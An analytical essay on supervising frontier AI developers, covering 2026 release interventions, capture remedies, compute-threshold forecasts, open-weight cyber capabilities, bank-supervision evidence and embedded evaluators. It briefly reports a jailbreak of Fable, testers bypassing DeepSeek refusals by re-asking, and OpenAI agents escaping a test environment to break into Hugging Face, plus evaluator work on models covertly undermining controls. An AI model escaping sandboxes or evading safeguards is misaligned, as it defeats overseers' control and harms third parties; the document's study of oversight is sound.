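ARI claimed in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but gave no example alongside the claim. News reports describe two episodes in June 2026 that partly fit this description.

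The harsher one involved Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Three days after its release, on June 12, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat without details. Axios quoted an unnamed source for this account, and Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* repeated it. The source also said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The company said the department's letter did not explain what had caused the concern.

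A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, apparently prompted the export controls, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The government was thus relying on one large technology company for what it knew about another. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

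Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A presidential order earlier that month had invited developers to show the government such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but participation was voluntary. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*).

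On the same day, Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30. Mint reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing these two models and future ones.

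ARI is right about the criteria, because there was no published threshold against which either company could have checked its model. It is less accurate about "preventing" releases, because the government forced one model off the market after its release and requested the delay of another. Two episodes in one month are also weak evidence for "regularly".

It is harder to judge why the two companies were treated differently. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, perhaps because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But the Pentagon had already named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military uses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history makes it hard to distinguish a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration dislikes. Published criteria would at least have let outsiders ask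 whether the two models met the same test.

ARI would let only certain senior officials issue emergency orders. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Anthropic order would have expired on June 15 unless the government had applied to a court, whereas the controls lasted 18 days. Court review would do much less to address capture, because a developer has no reason to challenge an official who fails to act.

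### Remedies and what they cost

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills collects remedies for capture that bank and nuclear regulators have tried. Most of them work by putting some distance between officials and firms, so the regulator loses some of the knowledge that close supervision is meant to provide.

Rotating supervisors is meant to keep them from deferring to the developer, but they then spend a larger share of their time learning the job. Wills suggests the five-year limit that the Federal Reserve already applies to its senior officers. If a new supervisor needs a year to learn how a developer works, she would spend a fifth of a five-year posting learning, and more than two-fifths of a posting that lasts 2.3 years, the average for senior officers at the largest New York banks. The regulator can reduce the loss by moving the team's members at different times,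 though the longest-serving member may then pass on her deference as well as her knowledge.

A cooling-off period would stop a supervisor from joining a firm she has overseen until several years after she leaves government. The regulator would lose none of her knowledge while she stays, but the job would be less attractive to the people who know most about frontier models, since they have the best-paid alternatives. With a pay gap as large as the AI Office's, a long ban might leave the regulator with officials who are independent but cannot follow a developer's explanation. A ban limited to the one firm an official supervised would deter fewer applicants, but if ten firms were on the list, she could still want to please the other nine as possible employers.

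Overlapping agencies make capture harder because a firm has to win over more than one of them. But two agencies that each watched ten developers closely would need 300 to 400 specialists between them, and one agency already struggles to find half that number. If they split the available experts instead, each agency would understand the firms less well. The agencies may also work against each other. While OFHEO worried about the mortgage companies' safety, the housing department set the companies' targets for lending to poorer households. Lockhart believes those targets were too high and helped lower lending standards.

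Peer review, in which outsiders check the supervisors' work, probably preserves the most knowledge. The team stays in place and has to write down why it accepted a developer's argument, which also helps whoever replaces it. But the reviewers need access to the developer's secrets and enough expertise to disagree. Wills also suggests moving work off the firm's premises, hiring people with different outlooks, appointing a devil's advocate, and examining one issue across several firms. OFHEO did something like the last of these in 2008, when it reorganised its examiners by type of risk so that one credit team reviewed both companies.

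### Few firms or large firms?

OFHEO and the New York Fed each supervised a few very large firms, so their histories cannot show whether the number of firms or their size weakened the regulator. Evidence from industries with thousands of members suggests that capture does not require a small number of firms. Stigler drew some of his evidence from occupational licensing, where trades with thousands of members often control the boards that regulate them. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists told cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop trading, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that competition law applied to the board. Trade associations overcome Olson's problem by attracting members with insurance, training or a journal, then spending part of the membership fees on lobbying.

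The firms' size seems to explain more of the danger than their small number. A very large firm can pay for lobbyists on its own, outbid the government for staff, and become too useful to shut down. The number of firms matters more for daily contact with the regulator, because only a regulator with few firms to supervise can assign a whole team to one company. Having few developers also makes it easier for them to act together, but only if they want the same thing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and each has published its own proposal for federal legislation.

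A short list of firms also makes the regulator easier to watch, though mainly when it is harsh. Reporters knew the outline of the June order within a day because Anthropic complained in public. If a supervisor accepts a poor safety test, the developer has no reason to complain, and confidentiality rules will usually keep the decision secret. Peer reviewers would therefore do more good by looking at cases where a team decided not to act.

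Supervising more companies would do little to weaken the largest developers. If the same rules also covered a thousand smaller companies, OpenAI and Google would be just as rich and as hard to replace, and their regulator would have less time to understand them.

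## The case that the group will not stay small

Other sceptics question an assumption shared by supporters of close supervision and critics who fear capture, that the regulator will continue to have only about a dozen firms to watch. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a capability that only the richest developers can afford this year may be within reach of dozens of others a few years later. If any one of those developers publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run or modify it without having to train their own.

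This is a problem for a supervisor because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. A model that can break into a hospital's network remains about as dangerous once thirty rivals can do the same, except for whatever defenders have fixed in the meantime. Rivals can also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research organisation that tracks the industry, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

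### Forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will have exceeded various training compute thresholds by the end of each year up to 2028. The work came out of GovAI, which also published much of the case for close supervision.

They began with the total computing power the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute among notable models in a public database between 2017 and 2023, and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times the weight. They then allotted 40 per cent of the computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, to training released models. The rest goes to research experiments and running finished models.

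Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 per cent of the compute, and models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest took about 9 per cent. They assumed that roughly this pattern will hold, and that the largest model will usually take between 5 and 50 per cent of a year's training compute, which determines its size. Their program filled each size band with models until the compute ran out, then counted how many exceeded each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

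The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year. They give the range in brackets a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
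| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute, and the American states set theirs at 10^26. The median forecasts imply about 17 new models above the states' threshold in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so the list would grow faster each year.

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they took many of their assumptions from the same years and some of the ranges are wide. For models above 10^24 operations by 2023, the predicted range was 13 to 44 and the actual number was 19. The database also omits obscure models, which lowers the forecast, though few models near the frontier are obscure. On the other hand, some of the models counted may fall outside the law, such as video generators or models available only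 in China.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast by a different method. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is only mild confirmation.

Actual counts are harder to find, but in 2026 Crowell & Moring reported only a handful of models above 10^26 operations, fewer than the 12 at the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of that year. The forecast may be too high. Developers have put a lot of compute into testing training methods before committing to bigger runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used only 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though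 it labels that estimate speculative. If it is right, GPT-5 alone would not have brought OpenAI under the state laws. Epoch publishes no figure for most of the flagship models released since then.

### Models are not firms

A supervisor assigns teams to developers, so she needs a forecast of how many developers there will be, which is slightly different from a forecast of models. Epoch AI lists 33 models through mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only twelve developers made them. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which is more than half the list.

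The forecasts could come true without any growth in the number of firms. Developers would have to release about 36 models a year to get from 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 to the median forecast of 165 four years later. Twelve firms could do that by releasing three each a year. OpenAI released its eight in little more than two years. For the states' threshold, the median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 requires about 20 a year, or two each from ten firms. Each supervisory team would have more models to examine, but the regulator would not need more teams for that reason alone.

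Kumar and Manning expect more developers to attempt the largest training runs, and cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. But they built this judgement about the industry into their model, by favouring scenarios in which the largest run takes a smaller share of all training compute, so their results cannot confirm it. Newcomers can also fall behind. Inflection's two entries on Epoch's list only just reach 10^25, while xAI's Grok-3 took about 46 times as much compute.

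The number of firms further from the frontier is certainly larger. In August 2026 the EU AI Office wrote to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That count leaves out providers that had done either.

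### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator could keep the list from lengthening by setting its threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 models a year would meet that threshold from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. If each firm released two, that would be seven or eight firms. A stricter threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and a looser one of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. These forecasts are considerably uncertain, and the 90 per cent range for the one-tenth threshold in 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

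The forecast number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady largely because it is calculated from shares of total compute. Suppose that the largest run takes 15 per cent of a year's training compute and that the models within a factor of ten of it average 40 per cent of its size. Each then takes an average of 6 per cent of the total. If the whole group takes 90 per cent, it contains 90 / 6 = 15 models. If these shares held, the group would still contain 15 models even if total compute quadrupled the next year.

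Past model releases are better evidence. Developers released 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The number varied widely but did not rise steadily, even though total compute grew several times over. The estimate for 2024 is higher, at 31, because the largest known model that year was small compared with what the industry was spending. A threshold that moves with the largest model therefore covers a small group only while some developer keeps pulling ahead, because if the leaders pause, others catch up and the group grows.

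A moving threshold also has practical difficulties. The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret, and one record-breaking model could release several other firms from their duties overnight. Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold by the largest model that exists at the start of a period of, say, three months, which would at least give firms some notice. They also point out that a moving threshold makes sense if the newest capabilities are the most worrying, but that it would stop covering a model that is still dangerous once others overtook it.

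### Two errors of a fixed threshold

If a leading developer trains a model with 10^26 operations this year, a smaller rival uses 10^25, and both quadruple their compute every year, the rival will reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years and cross the states' threshold. It will still use only a tenth of the leader's compute, but the regulator will have one more developer to supervise. This has happened before at lower levels of compute. According to Epoch AI, only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone.

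Better training methods cause the opposite error. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, or 1/27 of the original. A newcomer could then match today's leader without reaching even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. If the original run cost $100 million and the price of computing stayed the same, the newcomer would pay $3.7 million.

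Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, just over a quarter of what GPT-4 took. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The EU's compute threshold would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. Grok 4, which xAI released only six months before Kimi K2.5, scored about the same but used some 86 times the compute, according to an estimate that Epoch calls speculative.

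No single adjustment can correct both errors. A regulator would have to raise a compute threshold of 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years to follow a frontier that grows fourfold each year, but lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering every model as capable as today's best. The two thresholds would be about 1,700 times apart. A test based on spending or revenue would not solve the problem either, since it could easily miss a capable newcomer with a small budget. The European Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities regardless of compute, but officials must know that the model exists and find time to test it.

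### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models lagged behind the best models overall from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when the open-weight model had to score higher outright. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

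An earlier analysis found an average delay of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure open-weight models have not been catching up. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the delay. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

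General scores may hide differences in the skills that worry governments most. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at cyberattack skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. The tasks ranged from ones for a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks required 32 steps through a corporate network, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

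AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on cyber tasks. Its testers trust the short tasks more than the simulated attacks because they had fewer simulated attacks and, when a model stalled in one, could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. They also warn against assuming that open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill made in April 2026 by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

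By October the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks was its successor, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind. In another test that month, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The delay is less reassuring because open-weight models cost less to run. At advertised rates, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who got past DeepSeek's few refusals by asking again.

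A supervisor can tell a company to withdraw a closed model or to monitor how customers use it. Neither is possible once the weights are public, because copies may be on private computers anywhere and their owners can remove the safeguards. Close supervision can still provide warning. If a team finds a dangerous skill in a closed model, defenders may have around half a year before somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same skill.

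### The developers just behind the frontier

Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. The table lists the main ones that Epoch and AISI track, along with Mistral, Europe's best-known developer.

| Developer | Country | Example models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Public |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | Public |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Public |
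| Alibaba | China | Qwen3, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Public for some models |
| Mistral AI | France | Mixtral, Mistral Large 2 | Public for some models |

Several richer companies could join the frontier if they chose to. When Epoch AI searched for very large models, it looked especially closely at companies known to have enough hardware to train them, including Microsoft and NVIDIA in the United States and ByteDance in China. Huawei and Saudi Aramco have each trained a model using slightly more than 10^25 operations.

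American frontier developers publish weights too. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b and Google has released Gemma 4, both less capable than the companies' best closed models. A team assigned to OpenAI could at least examine such a model before the company published it.

The Chinese models also fall below the legal thresholds for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the states'. Epoch has no public estimate for their newest successors, which may be larger. Chinese models are no longer of interest only to researchers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can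 do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

### Why the front may stay small

Defenders of a short list can accept nearly all of this and reply that leading is getting more expensive even as following gets cheaper. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

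If both trends continue for three years, a developer at the frontier that spends $100 million on a training run today would pay about $4.3 billion for its newest model, which few companies could afford. Matching today's model would by then cost $3.7 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

So far the group has stayed small. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have the highest scores in Epoch's May 2026 index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, covers five of the world's top frontier developers, and in October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* referred to China's "six leading AI firms". That makes eleven, though Epoch's researchers chose which developers to include and were not trying to count every one that a law might cover.

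Other developers could still join the leaders if they had enough money. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers, all American, together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest could supply another competitor if one company gathered enough of it, though Epoch expects the leaders' share to grow in 2026. The number of models near the frontier is also uncertain. In 2025, Epoch forecast that developers might release 11 models in 2030 that are within a factor of ten of the largest. That number could be only 3 if progress disappoints and just one or two developers are willing to keep spending, or 56 if AI proves lucrative and investment spreads widely.

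The reply is weakest if progress stops depending on enormous training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that European regulators have relied, without saying so, on having a few familiar leading companies. He thinks many more firms could produce frontier models if gains come from teaching models to reason instead of from larger pretraining runs (the initial training on vast amounts of text). He wrote early in 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs.

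Events since then have only partly matched his argument. Chinese developers have built strong models with modest compute, but they have stayed some months behind the leaders. That lag keeps the leading group small enough to supervise closely, but it is also about all the warning supervisors can give before developers outside the group have similar models. Even with a team at every leading American developer, supervisors would have nobody at Moonshot or Z.ai, which might be half a year from releasing a model with similar skills.

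## Does more supervisory attention make a firm safer?

A team of fifteen or twenty supervisors is worth paying for only if it makes a developer behave more safely. Nobody has measured this in AI, where no government yet supervises a developer so closely. Economists have measured it in American banking, using Federal Reserve records of how many hours its supervisors spend on each bank, and a case in which one region lost nearly all its examiners when an office moved.

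### Three studies of banks

Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others gives the wrong answer, because supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them. In the 2019 working-paper version of *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), banks with poor supervisory ratings received two to three times as many hours as highly rated ones, even after allowing for size. Someone comparing hours with losses might therefore conclude that supervision makes banks worse. To avoid this problem, the researchers needed banks that got extra attention for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

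A mid-sized bank gets more attention from Federal Reserve supervisors if its district has few large banks, because officials in each district concentrate on their own biggest banks. The boundaries of the twelve districts reflect where the country's banking centres were in 1913. By December 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, a hundred times as much as the largest in the St Louis district.

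To check this, Hirtle and colleagues used supervisors' confidential time records from 2006 to 2014. They predicted how many hours supervisors would spend on each bank from its size, number of legal entities, lines of business, recent performance and supervisory rating. Supervisors spent more than twice the predicted hours on the five largest banks in each district and any nearly as large as the fifth. The researchers then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the results.

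The top-ranked banks, which supervisors watched closely, had steadier earnings and 15 to 25 per cent lower ratios of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in earnings volatility. That reduction protects a bank from default about as well as another 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable than the others and did not grow significantly more slowly.

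I would trust the comparison of loans more than the figure for hours. The same researchers had estimated in a 2016 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that top-ranked banks received only 15 to 50 per cent more hours than similar banks. If less extra attention produced the same reduction in risk, each extra hour must have achieved more, so the figure for hours is a poor guide to how many supervisors an AI regulator should hire. A bank that dominates its region may also be cautious for other reasons, for example because it doesn't want to lose a valuable local business. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks by market share and tried several other checks, but acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

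The study also leaves out most of the very largest banks, because they have no lower-ranked counterpart in another district. Supporters cite the dedicated teams that supervise these banks as a model for AI. The results therefore suggest that extra attention helps at ordinary regional banks, but provide little evidence about a team of twenty at a firm the size of JPMorgan.

An office move in the 1980s was a more drastic test. The regional office that oversaw savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, in several states had to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department quit rather than move. That left two field agents to monitor almost 500 thrifts.

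*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the thrifts then made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more heavily on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), reported that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

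This is good evidence of cause and effect because the examiners left because of a relocation, and thrifts elsewhere were subject to identical regulations. A bad regional economy is an alternative explanation, since it could increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, as Manela (2018) noted when discussing an early version of the study. But a slump should also have hurt otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor, and Kandrac and Schlusche found none of the same patterns in those.

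The thrifts lost almost all their supervision, so their experience doesn't show whether a firm's twentieth supervisor adds anything to the first nineteen. That may make it more relevant to AI than the study of regional banks, because state officials currently receive developers' own summaries of their risks, and a developer's first few full-time supervisors would be a big change from that. I expect those first few to achieve more per person than later ones, though neither study tests this.

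Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, also considered what a regulator gives up when it concentrates on a few firms. They built a structural model, a set of equations describing how people make a choice and what results from it. The equations cover how supervisory hours reduce a bank's risk, how much supervisors care about banks of different sizes, and how scarce the hours are. They estimated these quantities from the Federal Reserve's records of hours, then used the model to work out what would have happened if supervisors had faced different constraints.

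A study of Federal Reserve bank supervision found that supervision significantly affects risk and has large economies of scale. Roughly, a bank with twice the assets needs less than twice the supervisory hours for the same benefit. That is encouraging for a regulator with a few large firms. But after 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, and the study's model indicates that this increased risk on average across all banks. Eisenbach (2016) had earlier reported something similar for periods of stress, when supervisors spent less time on small banks and the same time on large ones.

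A higher average may be acceptable, since the failure of a giant bank does far more harm than the failure of a small one. An AI regulator with only a dozen firms would not have to make this choice among them, but somebody would still have decided that developers off the list should get less attention. The estimates also depend on the model's equations. If these leave out some of the reasons supervisors allocate their time as they do, such as pressure from Congress, the model will give a wrong picture of what supervisors were trying to achieve.

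All three teams included economists who worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and has an interest in the answer. Their agreement is still some evidence because their methods differ so much. Hirtle and colleagues also cite other researchers who found that banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed. All three papers appeared before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

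### From loan files to AI models

Kandrac and Schlusche could count failures because thrifts failed in large numbers, but large banks seldom fail, so Hirtle and colleagues had to rely on loan losses and earnings volatility. A supervisor of AI developers would have even less to count. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and supervision cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 37 per cent without supervision and 61 per cent with it. Neither ten years without a catastrophe nor a single catastrophe would therefore do much to prove whether supervision works.

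Bank researchers can partly avoid this problem because they know which smaller troubles tend to come before a failure. An examiner can check loan files for missed payments and compare a bank's capital ratio (its own funds as a share of its assets, often weighted by risk) with a legal minimum, but frontier AI has no agreed measures like these.

A count of recorded safety incidents could be misleading, because closer supervision uncovers a larger share of them. If a dedicated supervisory team halves a developer's incidents from 100 to 50 but raises the share discovered from 20 to 60 per cent, recorded incidents will rise from 20 to 30 even though the developer has become safer.

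A more promising measure might be the share of planted violations that a developer's monitoring systems catch, because it does not depend on how hard people look for real incidents. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents in this adversarial way and has run a similar exercise at OpenAI. Developers could still target the measure itself by tuning their monitors to the tricks that evaluators usually try.

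The ways supervision might improve a firm seem easier to transfer to AI developers than the measurements. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision gives risk managers more weight in arguments with the people who run the business, pushes the bank to invest in better data, and spreads good practice from one bank to another, none of which requires a capital ratio. A developer's head of safety who wants to postpone a release would be in a stronger position if an official were going to ask about it next week. But even for banks, these are only conjectures, because the time records don't show what supervisors did that made the difference.

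### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to a trial of closer supervision in AI began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

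In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests shortly before a model's release could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it has since become an embedded evaluator itself.

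The two companies have now made these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, with access like an employee's |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluate models and try to defeat their safeguards (still at an early stage) |
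| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly undermine their controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September pledge. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted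 material. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they can examine training data, code and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions OpenAI has agreed to, and only with employees it has selected.

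Apollo can publish what those employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Bank supervisors put the same question to several people, but this technique loses much of its value when the company chooses who answers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. Their dispute with the company gives them a motive to criticise it, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

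METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Donors cover its costs, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would cover much of the $100 million a year that 200 supervisors might cost, but METR has plenty of other research to pay for. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

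None of these people work for a regulator. The developer chose them, negotiated what they could see and can decline to renew the arrangement. They cannot stop a release, fine the company or compel anyone to hand over a document. Bank supervisors have these powers or close equivalents. Part of the damage among the thrifts came from a shortage of officials to close insolvent ones, a job no evaluator could do. Both companies signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside evaluators or auditors, but it is voluntary.

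The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority seems undeniable to me. Whether these ties compromise METR's independence is harder to settle, since METR has already published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic.

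Those findings came out on November 5, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team, in which METR spent about eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

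Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered that, so access clearly helped. The work also took few people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. The New York Fed devoted about forty times as much staff time to each of its largest companies every year.

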